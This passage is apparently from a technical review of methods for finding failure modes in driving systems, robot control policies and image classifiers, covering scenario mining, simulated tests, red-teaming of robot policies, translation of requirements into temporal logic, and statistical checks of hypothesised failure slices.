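In *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*, Deng, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe another 2026 entry, in which a coding agent wrote the programs and those that worked well on training logs were kept as examples. NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* (2026) uses dashcam video and extends the task to descriptions in which one event causes another.

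Log balanced accuracy, a simpler measure than HOTA, may be more useful to an auditor. It averages the rate at which a method recognises logs that contain the event and the rate at which it recognises logs that do not. The highest score among the leading 2026 entries was about 81%. Suppose both rates are 80% and the event occurs in 10 of 1,000 logs. The search would find 8 of the 10, but it would also return 198 logs without the event, so only about 4% of its results would be right. Someone would have to check these results before drawing any conclusion about the audited system.

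### When "passing" is not "overtaking"

AutoMine rewords each description before writing the program, because language models can produce different code for sentences that mean the same thing. Its instructions forbid some substitutions that look harmless, including "overtaking" for "passing", "merging" for "changing lanes" and "parked" for "stopped".

A car can pass something stationary, such as a parked van, but overtaking usually means that both vehicles are moving in the same direction and the one behind gets ahead. RefAV's example of overtaking requires both cars to be moving, so a program for "passing" would need to drop that condition.

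A search that treats overtaking a moving cyclist and passing a parked car as the same situation can hide a failure. Suppose planning software makes a mistake in 8 of 20 cases with a moving cyclist (40%) and in 9 of 180 cases with a parked car (5%). The combined rate is 17 mistakes in 200 cases, or 8.5%, so the auditor may not notice the problem with cyclists.

Functions can blur such distinctions too. RefAV's function for parked vehicles checks whether a vehicle moved less than 2 metres while it was observed. A car that waits at a red light throughout a 15-second log would therefore count as parked.

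### Broken and missing tracks

Cao and colleagues found that the automatic tracks contained missed objects, false objects, duplicates and identity switches, in which the tracker gives one object's number to another or gives the same object a new number. If a car disappears behind a bus while overtaking and comes out with a new number, the program treats it as two cars, neither of which completes the overtaking.

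AutoMine keeps a lost track open for a while and joins it to a later one if the position, time, type and size fit. It also runs the tracker backwards to recover the start of a track, and uses a VLM to remove boxes that contain no real object. These repairs raised HOTA-Track by 4.9 points but HOTA-Temporal by only 1.9. According to the team, this is because joining fragments mostly lengthened the tracks of objects the program had already found.

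Missing tracks are a particular problem for an auditor. If a detector overlooks a pedestrian in the dark and the tracks come from that detector, no program can return the pedestrian, so the search misses the failures it was meant to find. Tracks made by people or by a separate, more accurate system reduce this risk.

### Simulating a written test

A simulator can create the described situation, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for a car to record it. In *Text2Scenario*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2025) collected 92 written test descriptions: 23 from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 17 from the China New Car Assessment Program and 52 from testing experts. They set the described situations at various locations in the CARLA driving simulator to make 368 scenarios.

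A language model reads each description and fills in 17 fields, such as the type of road, the weather, and the position and behaviour of other vehicles. A program then matches the entries to prepared code and assembles that code into a file in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for driving tests. The program splits complex manoeuvres into simple ones, so "cutting in" becomes accelerating, changing lanes, cruising and slowing down.

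GPT-4 filled in 92% of the fields correctly on average. It was almost always right about traffic signs (100%) and the type of weather (99%), but less often about whether other road users sped up, slowed down or gave way (74%) and whether they changed lanes (77%). The errors were most common in the details that matter most for driving. When a description mentioned a vehicle cutting in from a lane of stationary traffic, the model sometimes produced one vehicle and no queue, which made the test easier than the one the auditor wrote.

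Fifteen students watched 23 of the finished scenarios and rated how well each matched its description. The average score was 0.97 out of 1. One of the lower scores went to a scenario about losing control on a wet road, in which the simulated road was not slippery.

The team ran four driving systems through the scenarios. Apollo and Autoware are widely used systems made of separate modules. Interfuser is a single neural network that combines several sensors, and Dora-RS relies on cameras alone. The table shows the number of problems found.

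| System | Rule violations | Collisions | Time-outs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 31 | 23 | 49 | 103 |
| Autoware | 37 | 11 | 19 | 67 |
| Interfuser | 76 | 49 | 60 | 185 |
| Dora-RS | 61 | 67 | 50 | 178 |

Some of the 533 problems point to specific weaknesses in the driving systems. For example, Apollo hit an unlit motorcycle at dusk, and Dora-RS hit a parked car's door as it opened. Other problems may not be the driving system's fault. Cai and colleagues traced Apollo's many time-outs to the software that connects it to the simulator, which may sometimes lose the connection. Lost connections can also cause collisions.

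The totals also don't show which descriptions are failure modes. To identify them, the auditor needs the failure rate for each description and has to watch the runs to confirm that the simulator showed what the text described.

### Simulating crash reports

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on its roads to report every collision. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) turned these reports into tests for Autoware. It started with 387 reports from 2019 to April 2024, removed rear-end collisions, and used a language model to extract the details from the remaining 180. Merging similar cases and dropping very simple ones left 33 seed scenarios.

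The language model identified the types of road users correctly in 97.6% of cases and their positions in 87.8%. People corrected its mistakes before the team built the scenarios. All 33 ran in CARLA, and 31 matched their reports. In the other two, vehicles acted at the wrong time.

The crashes in the reports involved other companies' vehicles, so they are only a source of difficult situations and no evidence about Autoware. To get more variety, a program changed speeds, paths, vehicle types, weather, traffic lights and obstacles. It built each scenario by adding one element to an earlier scenario, so developers can compare the two and see which addition changed the car's behaviour. This produced 4,373 files. After removing similar ones, the team ran 1,832 of them and recorded 1,788 unexpected behaviours:

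| Behaviour | Count |
|---|---|
| Jerky or abrupt movement | 1,143 |
| Failure to reach the destination or stop correctly | 223 |
| Failure to start | 185 |
| Collision | 179 |
| Misreading a signal or obstacle | 58 |

Nearly two thirds of the total are comfort problems, and their number depends on how much jerkiness the team chose to tolerate. The 179 collisions are more serious. The team counted a collision whenever the car's acceleration changed extremely abruptly, so an auditor should replay these runs to confirm that the car hit something.

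Scenarios with two other road users accounted for 62.5% of collisions, although they were only about half as common as scenarios with one. A collision was therefore at least three times as likely with two other road users as with one. The finding that 73.7% of collisions happened in rain or fog is harder to interpret, because its significance depends on what share of all runs had such weather. If two thirds of them did, the effect of weather would be small.

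Ji and colleagues then looked for the causes in Autoware's code. On slippery roads, the car sometimes failed to start because the software applied strong throttle while turning the wheels sharply, which made the front tires slip. This is a real weakness in how Autoware handles slippery roads. Another kind of failure to start was more common in scenarios with more vehicles because complex scenarios took longer to load, not because Autoware had trouble with nearby traffic. Autoware's control modules were already running when the destination arrived, and they kept waiting for a route. The team fixed this by changing the order in which the modules started.

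## Finding failures of robot and control policies

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, which an auditor can mark right or wrong. A robot policy acts many times a second, and each action changes what it observes next. A gripper that closes a centimetre too far to the left may hold a cup for five seconds, then drop it on the way to the shelf. No single action is clearly the mistake, so the auditor marks the whole rollout as a success or a failure.

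Rollouts also take far more time and effort than classifications. On hardware, someone has to reset the scene and watch the robot, and an accurate simulator for a camera-based policy can take months to set up. A short test reveals only large drops in success rate, because a policy that succeeds 65% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 80% in 20 trials. Much of the research is therefore about choosing rollouts well or predicting their results without running them.

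### Predicting failures from edited camera images

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested two policies for a robot arm that picks up objects from a table. Both had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations under fixed lighting and succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials. An operator marks the target object with a point, so the policies need no text.

The method, RoboART, predicts how a policy will cope with a change that nobody has set up in the laboratory:

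1. The auditor describes a change, such as "add a person close to the table".
2. An image editor, Imagen 3, applies it to photographs that the robot's cameras took at the start of earlier runs. It makes four versions of each, and a VLM picks the best one or rejects all four.
3. The policy's own network turns each edited photograph into a vector. A program measures the cosine distance s from this vector to the nearest vectors of ordinary starting photographs.
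4. The photograph counts as an anomaly if s exceeds a threshold τ.
5. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of anomalies.

RoboART sets the threshold τ using ordinary photographs that the policy did not train on, so that the share of them counted as anomalies equals the policy's failure rate under ordinary conditions. For a policy that succeeds 65% of the time, about 35 of 100 ordinary photographs will score above τ. If 90 of 100 photographs with a raised table score above τ, RoboART predicts a 10% success rate with the table raised.

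The calculation assumes that a policy fails about as often as its surroundings are unfamiliar to it. To test this, the team ran more than 500 hardware trials, at least 20 per policy in each of twelve conditions: three light colours, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person nearby and a different table height. The table compares predictions with results. Its last two rows use real photographs of the changed scenes instead of edited ones. The hybrid policy combines learned control with a motion planner.

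| Measure | Hybrid policy | Purely learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between predicted and real success, edited photographs | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error in success rate, edited photographs | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, real photographs | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error, real photographs | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The predictions were good enough to help choose which conditions to test on hardware. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height by a few centimetres would harm the hybrid policy's performance much more than having a person stand nearby. In the trials, the height change cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person's presence made little difference.

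The predicted rates themselves are less reliable. Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly within the noise of 20 trials, but chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 0.09. Real photographs did not give smaller errors, so better image editing might not help much, though there were only about 20 photographs per condition.

RoboART examines only the first moment of a run, so it can't predict a failure that develops later from an ordinary-looking start. It also misses changes that a camera can't record, such as an object that looks the same but weighs more. Its image editor changes the colour of the light without changing the shadows, and it edits the overhead and wrist camera images separately, so a new object may have a different shape in each view.

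The team then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst. After further training, success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold with other light and table colours. These gains are relative to the original policy, so some of the improvement may come from extra training of any kind.

### Searching through changes to a scene

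RoboART uses a list of changes that the auditor chose in advance. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024, first titled *From Mystery to Mastery*) instead trains a second policy to search for changes that make the policy being tested fail.

RoboMD starts with real or simulated rollouts under known changes. For a task in which a robot lifts a cube, there were 21 changes to the colour or size of objects, the colour of the robot and the lighting. Each rollout comes with an image, a short description such as "Change the can color to red", and its result. A network combines the image and the description into a vector of 512 numbers. Training pulls together rollouts with the same result and pushes apart those with different results, by minimising the sum over pairs of

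- d, if both rollouts succeeded or both failed;
- max(0, m − d), if one succeeded and the other failed.

Here d is the distance between the two vectors and m is a chosen margin. With m = 1, two failures at a distance of 0.3 add 0.3 to the sum. A failure and a success at the same distance add 0.7, and they add nothing once they are at least 1 apart.

The searching policy then moves through this space using reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. It receives a reward if the nearest known rollout was a failure and a penalty if that rollout was a success. Straying far from known rollouts and repeating the same move both reduce the reward. No robot moves during this search, so it uses few resources. But the search extrapolates from old failures without observing new ones, so each prediction still needs a rollout to confirm it.

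One test used 500 pairs of rollouts, each with one success and one failure, and measured how often methods ranked the two correctly. RoboMD was right for 76% to 84% of pairs, depending on the task, and no VLM exceeded 59%, including GPT-4o with five worked examples. RoboMD had trained on the audited policy's own rollouts, which probably explains much of its lead. The VLMs also date from 2024.

RoboMD was less accurate on changes it had not trained on. Across four simulated tasks, its accuracy on 21 such changes was 61%, 68%, 80% and 74%. With so few changes, 61% is hard to distinguish from guessing between success and failure. On a real arm, it correctly ranked a loaf of bread it had not trained on as more likely to cause failure than three objects it had trained on.

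RoboMD's ranking of failures was useful for repairing a cube-lifting policy. Retraining the policy on 1.3 GB of data from the highest-ranked failures raised its success rate from 67.9% to 92.8%. The success rate reached 75.4% with the same amount of data from another set of three failures, and 85.5% with 9 GB covering all the known failures.

### Asking a language model for a difficult start

A simulated rollout starts from a list of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2024) has a language model change these numbers to try to make the audited policy fail. The paper's program, LLMTester, gives GPT-4o-mini a description of the task, a starting state, limits on each number, simple human suggestions and examples of earlier bad attempts. The model analyses the situation, predicts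 what will happen, writes a plan for making the situation harder and works out the new numbers.

In one task, three simulated agents had to reach three landmarks without colliding. They did this within eight steps when they started from the original positions. The language model moved the agents and landmarks so that the agents' paths crossed, and two agents collided. Its other plans included moving two landmarks to create a bottleneck.

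The team compared LLMTester with MDPFuzz, an earlier program that makes random changes to starting states and keeps the promising ones. Each program ran 3,000 tests on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and 2,000 on each of the other tasks. To measure variety, the researchers divided the range of each number into intervals and counted how many different combinations of intervals occurred during failed runs.

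| Task | Failures, MDPFuzz | Failures, LLMTester | Different states, MDPFuzz | Different states, LLMTester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 56 | 150 | 43 | 43 |
| Two-legged walking | 92 | 197 | 1,468 | 2,033 |
| Driving, policy trained by rewards | 80 | 297 | 1,657 | 6,522 |
| Driving, policy trained by imitation | 129 | 198 | 4,012 | 6,398 |
| Three agents and landmarks | 111 | 180 | 872 | 1,448 |

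LLMTester found more failures than MDPFuzz in every task, but an auditor should not judge a search by that number alone. In the aircraft task, LLMTester found nearly three times as many failures without reaching more distinct states, so many of the extra ones were probably close variants of the same encounter. MDPFuzz was also a weak baseline in that task, since it found fewer failures than random starting states did.

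Language models handle small numerical changes badly. Asked to alter 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a model is more likely to choose 1 or 2 than 1.7. This is a problem when a starting state is already close to causing a crash and needs only a slight change. LLMTester therefore uses the language model for most starting states, but makes small random changes to those where the policy has already done poorly. In the three tasks where Xu and colleagues tested this combination, it found more failures than the language model alone, with 5% to 56% fewer calls to the model.

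Some starting conditions make failure unavoidable, so the failure is not evidence about the controller. For example, two aircraft may start too close together for any manoeuvre to prevent a collision. If even an ideal policy could not handle a starting condition, LLMTester records it as a bad attempt and shows it to the language model as an example to avoid.

The written plans could serve as hypotheses, but the study counts failures by starting state and doesn't report a failure rate for each plan. To test whether "landmarks that create a bottleneck" is a failure mode, an auditor would have to generate many such layouts and compare their failure rate with that of ordinary layouts.

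### Bending an object until the robot fails

A robot may also fail because an object has a slightly different shape. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for such shapes in a simulator. The method needs a few "handle" points on a 3D model of the object. Moving a handle bends the surface around it, while other points stay fixed.

A VLM, GPT-4o, can choose the handles. It receives a description of the task and four views of the object with numbered points, then proposes groups of points and describes in words what moving each group would do. In response to a second prompt, it ranks the groups by how realistic the new shape would be and how likely it is to make the robot fail. An optimiser then tries many ways of moving the chosen points, runs the policy on each shape and continues from the shapes with the lowest success rates.

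The table shows how far success fell, relative to the original object, when the VLM or a person chose the handles.

| Task | VLM's handles | Person's handles |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76.3% | 63.4% |
| Opening a drawer, policy reads numerical positions | 61.9% | 98.9% |
| Inserting a plug, policy reads numerical positions | 67.4% | 74.0% |
| Inserting a plug, policy starts from a 3D scan | 77.7% | 71.7% |

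The person did better than the VLM on the two policies that take only numerical positions as input. Goel and colleagues suggest that, in the plug task, people concentrated on the parts that touch, while the VLM chose parts that look distinctive. The VLM's drawer shapes caused fewer failures than the person's, even though they were much more distorted. The VLM also chose poorly for some industrial parts, such as USB connectors, perhaps because its training data contained few of them.

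A further test on the household objects measured the effects of handle choice and search method separately. When an optimiser chose how to move the handles, success fell by 76.3% with the VLM's handles and by 68.4% with randomly chosen ones. When the movements were random, success fell by 65.1% and 63.3% respectively. Most of the drop therefore came from bending the objects at all, and the VLM's choice of handles helped mainly when an optimiser chose the movements.

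The failures also occurred outside the simulator. The team 3D-printed two of the altered plugs and ran 40 trials with each. Success fell from 90% with the original plug to 22.5% and 55%, close to the simulated rates of 25% and 45%. Retraining the policies in simulation on the altered plugs raised success to 90% and 82.5%.

This search finds a shape that the robot fails on but doesn't explain why it fails. To identify a failure mode, an auditor still has to propose a description, such as "plugs with a narrower grip", and test other shapes that fit it.

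### Turning a written requirement into a formula

The methods so far use words to describe the conditions of a test. An auditor can instead define the failure in words and have a program search for conditions that cause it. The definition has to be exact enough for a computer to check, so the auditor or a language model translates it into **signal temporal logic** (STL), a language for statements about measurements over time.

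Two of its operators are enough for a simple example. G means "at every moment in the interval", and F means "at some moment in the interval". The requirement "for the first four seconds, the drone stays above 2 metres" becomes

G[0, 4] (height ≥ 2)

STL also measures by how much a run meets or violates a requirement. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines the margin for "v ≥ ε" at one moment as v − ε. For G, the margin of the whole run is the smallest margin in the interval, and for F it is the largest. A run with a positive margin meets the requirement, and one with a negative margin violates it. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the same sign convention.

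Suppose a simulator records the drone's height once a second:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (m) | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Height − 2 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The worst margin is −0.2, at second 3, so the run violates the requirement. The average height is almost 3 metres and the drone ends safely above the limit, but neither fact affects the result.

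The margin also guides the search, which engineers call falsification. An optimiser picks conditions such as wind speed and starting position, runs the simulation and reads the margin. If a light wind gives a worst margin of 0.9 and a stronger wind gives 0.4, both runs pass, but the second comes closer to failing, which a pass-or-fail result would not show. The optimiser can therefore try stronger winds until the margin becomes negative.

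Once the formula is correct, the check needs no image-text model and no judgement about whether a case fits the words. It works for controllers that read only numbers, and an auditor can inspect the formula, just as they can inspect RefProg's programs for driving logs. A negative margin shows that the controller can fail, but the auditor still has to find out how often it fails and what the failing runs have in common.

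### When the formula has a different meaning

A mistranslated time limit can hide the drone's failure. If the formula covers only the first two seconds, G[0, 2], the margins are 3.0, 1.1 and 0.4, and the same flight passes because the smallest is 0.4. The optimiser will then search for failures only in those two seconds, so running it longer will not reveal the dip at second 3.

Confusing the two operators has a larger effect. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) gives the example of a blind that "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". A small language model translated this with F, which only requires the blind to be closed at some moment. For the drone, F would give a margin of 3.0, and only a flight that stayed below 2 metres throughout would count as a violation.

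Converting units causes similar trouble. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 28,880 requirements and formulas, 73% of which need a calculation such as turning half an hour into 1,800 seconds or 10,000 feet into 3,048 metres. Its system uses ordinary software for this arithmetic instead of the language model.

Ye and Yin found that strong language models produced the right STL formula in a single attempt for about 89% of 500 requirements written by experts. At that rate, about 11 in 100 searches would look for the wrong thing. Accuracy rose to between 98.0% and 99.2% when a program translated each formula back into plain language and the user could correct it. For the faulty formula for the blind, the user would read that the blind is closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds" and notice the mistake. The smallest model tested barely improved because it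 could not use the corrections.

Other tests show much lower accuracy, mostly for linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language that uses true-or-false statements instead of measurements. On a difficult LTL test, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced valid formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. The best general language model in that comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 15.4%. A program that only checks whether a formula is valid would miss most of these errors. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) guarantee valid formulas by having a small model choose from fixed options, but note that these formulas can still have the wrong meaning.

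A translator also has to connect each word to the right quantity in the system. In tests reported in *GinSign* (2025), an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right every time. When the terms also had to refer to the right parts of the system, its accuracy was 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue and 38.8% for a warehouse. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) likewise found that translators scored nearly perfectly on older tests despite this weakness.

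For the drone, a simulator might record both height above the ground and altitude above sea level. At a site 500 metres above sea level, a formula that used altitude would have a margin of about 500 metres even when the drone hit the ground. Checking the formula's structure and time limit would not reveal this error, so the auditor should also check which recorded signal the formula uses.

All these figures measure translation alone. They don't show how many real failures a search finds once it has the right formula.

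### Describing a failed run in words

A log of thousands of measurements shows that a robot failed, but someone still has to work out why. A language model can write a first explanation. *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses such explanations to improve policies for a humanoid robot. The language model GPT-5.4 writes each policy as code from a description of the task. The finished policy takes only numbers as input, such as the positions of the robot and a box, and sends movement commands to a separate controller that handles balance and joints.

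HuGo runs the policy from 100 starting states and selects the first failed rollout. The language model writes a short program that summarises the measurements in at most 200 words and picks out important moments. The model then receives the summary, samples of the measurements and ten video frames, some from those moments and others evenly spaced, and describes what happened and why. Finally, it edits the code, and HuGo keeps the edit only if it improves the success rate over the 100 starts.

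The choice of frames seemed to matter. Starting from policies that almost never worked, refinement raised average success over four tasks to 30% with measurements alone, 31% with evenly spaced frames, 32% with frames from the selected moments, and 53% with both kinds of frame. Each task had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the exact gain is uncertain.

A policy for pressing a button succeeded 90% of the time in simulation but 20% of the time on the robot. The language model wrote that the hand was stopping a few centimetres short, a fault that did not occur in simulation, and instructed the policy to push further. After three improvements, the robot succeeded in nine of ten trials.

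A language model can identify the symptom of a failure without finding its cause, as happened when a robot had to lift a box from a stand. The robot knocked the box off because it moved its hands straight to the width of the box without first leaving space around it. The model detected that the box had been pushed but did not connect this with the path of the arms, and its edits never addressed the cause. When the researchers added a short hint about the geometry, success with one of the two movement controllers rose from 24.9% to 72.3%.

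Each account is also based on a single rollout, and the model that writes it does not receive the policy's success rate. Suppose a policy fails from 40 of 100 starts, 30 times by knocking the box and 10 times by dropping it. The first failure has a one-in-four chance of being a drop, in which case the account would describe the less common problem. An auditor could ask for accounts of ten or twenty failures, group those that agree, and count how often each problem occurs.

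### Controllers that read only numbers

Most of the evidence that conditions described in words can predict or expose a policy's failures comes from robots with cameras. The available tools suit these robots because they work on images. An image editor can add a person to a photograph, and CLIP can compare the result with a sentence. Neither tool works on a list of pressures, speeds and joint angles. To test a description such as "worn brakes" or "a heavier load", someone first has to decide which numbers in a simulator represent it.

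There is little direct evidence for numerical controllers. Xu and colleagues tested the aircraft system, the walker and the three agents, all in simple simulations. Goel and colleagues tested the drawer and plug policies, and a person chose better handles than the VLM did. Choi and colleagues diagnosed numerical policies, but they also used video, and their system was designed to write policies rather than audit them. None of these experiments involved a controller for a power grid, a chemical plant or an aircraft engine. Temporal logic is the most natural of the four approaches for such systems, but the recent temporal logic studies described here measured how well models translate requirements and did not search a working controller for violations.

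## Testing whether a described failure is real

Most of these searches end with a description and a set of errors that fit it. The two together don't show that the system fails unusually often on the cases described, though they look convincing. To find that out, an auditor has to collect cases that fit the description, whether or not the system got them right, and count the failures among them.

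### Why a group of errors can mislead

Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. If a test set has 200 such pictures, the classifier gets 20 wrong. A slice discovery method that looks for errors may return only those 20, so the auditor sees a coherent group with an accuracy of 0%. If the classifier is also 90% accurate on other zebras, the people make no difference to its accuracy, and collecting more pictures of zebras with people would waste effort.

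The design of these methods makes the mistake likely. For instance, with a high error weight γ, Domino can produce a group with low accuracy even if the system does well on most pictures of that kind.

A description can also be too narrow. If the classifier does badly on all zebras, "zebras with people" describes real failures but wrongly suggests that the people contribute to them. Testing the classifier on zebras without people would reveal this.

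*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such groups can be from the real slices. The classifier it tested failed to recognise a person in 5.6% of 202,599 celebrity portraits. The portraits have labelled attributes, so the team could calculate the true failure rates for pairs of attributes. The five worst slices all involved hats.

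The first group from Spotlight, a method that clusters the classifier's internal vectors, had a failure rate of 92%. Its overlap with each of the five worst slices was only about 0.32 on the Jaccard index, where 1 means identical sets of pictures. Domino's first group had a failure rate of 62% and an overlap of 0.13 to 0.24. This group contained 64% of all the portraits the classifier got wrong, so its members may have had little in common except the error. Both groups could reflect weaknesses that the labelled attributes don't cover, but an auditor could not act on them without a clearer description.

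### How often people draw the right conclusion

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people who look at such groups form correct hypotheses in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they made four groups with Domino, four with PlaneSpot and four by picking errors at random. PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues developed, reduces the network's internal vectors to two dimensions before clustering them.

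Fifteen students with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 pictures, wrote one hypothesis about where the network does worse, and marked the pictures that matched it. Three students reviewed each of the 60 slices, which gave 180 hypotheses.

Johnson and colleagues then used CLIP to find pictures that matched each hypothesis, checked the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these pictures was more than 20 points lower than on 100 typical pictures of the same object. They dropped 44 hypotheses that had fewer than 15 matching pictures, which left 136 to test.

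Of these hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for those based on Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The team drew the test pictures from the same collection as the errors that prompted the hypotheses, so some pictures may have been used for both. That would make the hypotheses look more accurate than they were.

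The 20-point margin is strict. A hypothesis with a 15-point gap counts as wrong, though a gap of that size could matter a great deal in a hospital. Domino did significantly better than random errors at every margin from 10 to 40 points, so the main result did not depend on choosing 20.

A description that fitted the slice well was no more likely to be correct, so an auditor can't judge a hypothesis by how well it fits the errors. The students marked about 13 of the 20 pictures as fitting their description when the pictures came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and about 9 when they were random errors. But among the Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses that fitted at least 15 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from those two methods.

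Studies that ask people which slices look most useful have the same weakness, because a false hypothesis about where a model fails can still match what people expect. To compare HiBug2 with HiBug, Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners which they preferred, based partly on whether the tags matched where they expected a model to fail.

The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave the same hypothesis for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one that showed broccoli on pizza. They gave three different hypotheses for 30%. The comparison was generous, because two descriptions counted as the same if either of two annotators thought so.

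The study used 15 students, five objects and one network, so its exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Radiologists or driving engineers know their own images better, so they might form better hypotheses.

### How the choice of test pictures changes the verdict

Johnson and colleagues repeated the test in two other ways. The table gives the percentage of hypotheses that were correct under each version.

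| Source of the slices | Main test | Compared with all pictures of the object | Different search as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35 | 20 | 48 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 41 | 67 |
| Domino | 73 | 53 | 89 |
| All | 51 | 37 | 68 |

The second version changes only the baseline, from the network's accuracy on the pictures that CLIP ranks closest to "a photo of broccoli" to its accuracy on all broccoli pictures. The closest pictures tend to show broccoli clearly, and the network recognised it in 88% of them, compared with 58% of all broccoli pictures. If it recognises broccoli in 60% of the pictures that match some hypothesis, the hypothesis counts as correct under the first version, because 60% is 28 points below the baseline, but not under the second, where it is 2 points above.

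The last version keeps the new baseline but changes the search to look for pictures that fit the hypothesis better than they fit the plain name of the object. In a trial with five hypotheses, 75% of the results matched their hypothesis, compared with 48% for the ordinary search. Accuracy on the matching pictures was also lower, at 30% instead of 47%.

The order of the three methods stayed the same throughout, but the verdicts on many individual hypotheses must have changed. An auditor should collect the baseline pictures with the same kind of search used for the slice, as in the main test, so that any bias toward easy pictures affects both.

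### AdaVision and Domino on fresh images

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats error grouping as a way to generate hypotheses, and introduces a separate tool to check them by trying to collect every case that fits a description. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* does a similar check with new images when it compares AdaVision with Domino.

Gao and colleagues took five descriptions from each method for each of six objects, including bananas, brooms and candles. They searched LAION-5B for each description and labelled the first 50 pictures that fitted it, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen. The table gives the average failure rate in percent. A second version of Domino used a captioning model instead of templates to produce its descriptions.

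| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision | 28.5 | 56.9 |
| Domino, filled-in templates | 8.6 | 20.4 |
| Domino, captioning model | 7.3 | 25.5 |
| "a photo of" the object | 1.3 | 15.7 |

AdaVision's descriptions led to far more failures, even for ResNet-50, which its users had not tested, so some of the descriptions describe pictures that are hard for classifiers in general. For ViT-H/14, Domino's descriptions led to fewer failures than ordinary ImageNet photographs did (11.5%), but several times as many as the plain phrase did.

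The figures for Domino exclude its unusable descriptions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". These made up 61.6% of the descriptions from templates and 33.3% of the descriptions from the captioning model. Other descriptions made sense but missed the cause of the errors. One described a woman sitting on a chair with a broom, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it.

The comparison put Domino at a disadvantage because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per category. At a failure rate of 11.5%, Domino had about six errors to divide among five slices, while AdaVision's users could search billions of pictures. With Domino's usual weight of γ = 10, the slices contained no errors, so the team had to raise it to 40. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for candles and wine bottles, and the team did its own labelling. These choices could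 have widened the gap, though they probably don't explain all of it.

### Testing one description

An auditor can test a single description in five steps:

1. Write down what counts as a match. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required a person in the picture and food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth.
2. Search a collection that did not suggest the hypothesis.
3. Mark each result as a match or off-topic before looking at the system's answer.
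4. Run the system on the matches and count its failures.
5. Measure the failure rate on ordinary cases from the same collection, found with the same kind of search.

The third step prevents the auditor from judging matches more strictly when the system got the picture right. For this reason, Johnson and colleagues hid the error rates from the people who marked the pictures.

Suppose a search returns 50 images, 40 of them match, and the system fails on 12 of the 40. The estimated failure rate is 30%. Another 40 images would give a slightly different figure, so the auditor needs a range as well. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples:

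[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.3), n is the number of matching images (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives a range of about 18% to 45%.

If the system fails on 10% of ordinary cases, the whole interval lies above that baseline. A slice with a true failure rate of 10% would produce 12 or more failures in 40 images only about once in 2,600 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

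The size of the gap is less certain. The lower end of the interval is 8 points above the baseline, so the auditor can't yet say that the gap exceeds the 10-point margin of Eyuboglu and colleagues. If the system failed on 30 of 100 matching images, the interval would run from 22% to 40%, and its lower end would be more than 10 points above the baseline.

Off-topic images can raise or lower the estimate. The table shows the results of the same search when the auditor handles the ten off-topic images in different ways.

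| Treatment of the ten off-topic images | Failures | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor leaves them out | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| The auditor includes them, and the system fails on one | 13 of 50 | 26% |
| The auditor includes them, but none shows the object, so every "not found" counts as a failure | 22 of 50 | 44% |

In the last row, the system was right about all ten extra images, yet the failure looks much worse. An automatic search without a human check could report either of the wrong figures.

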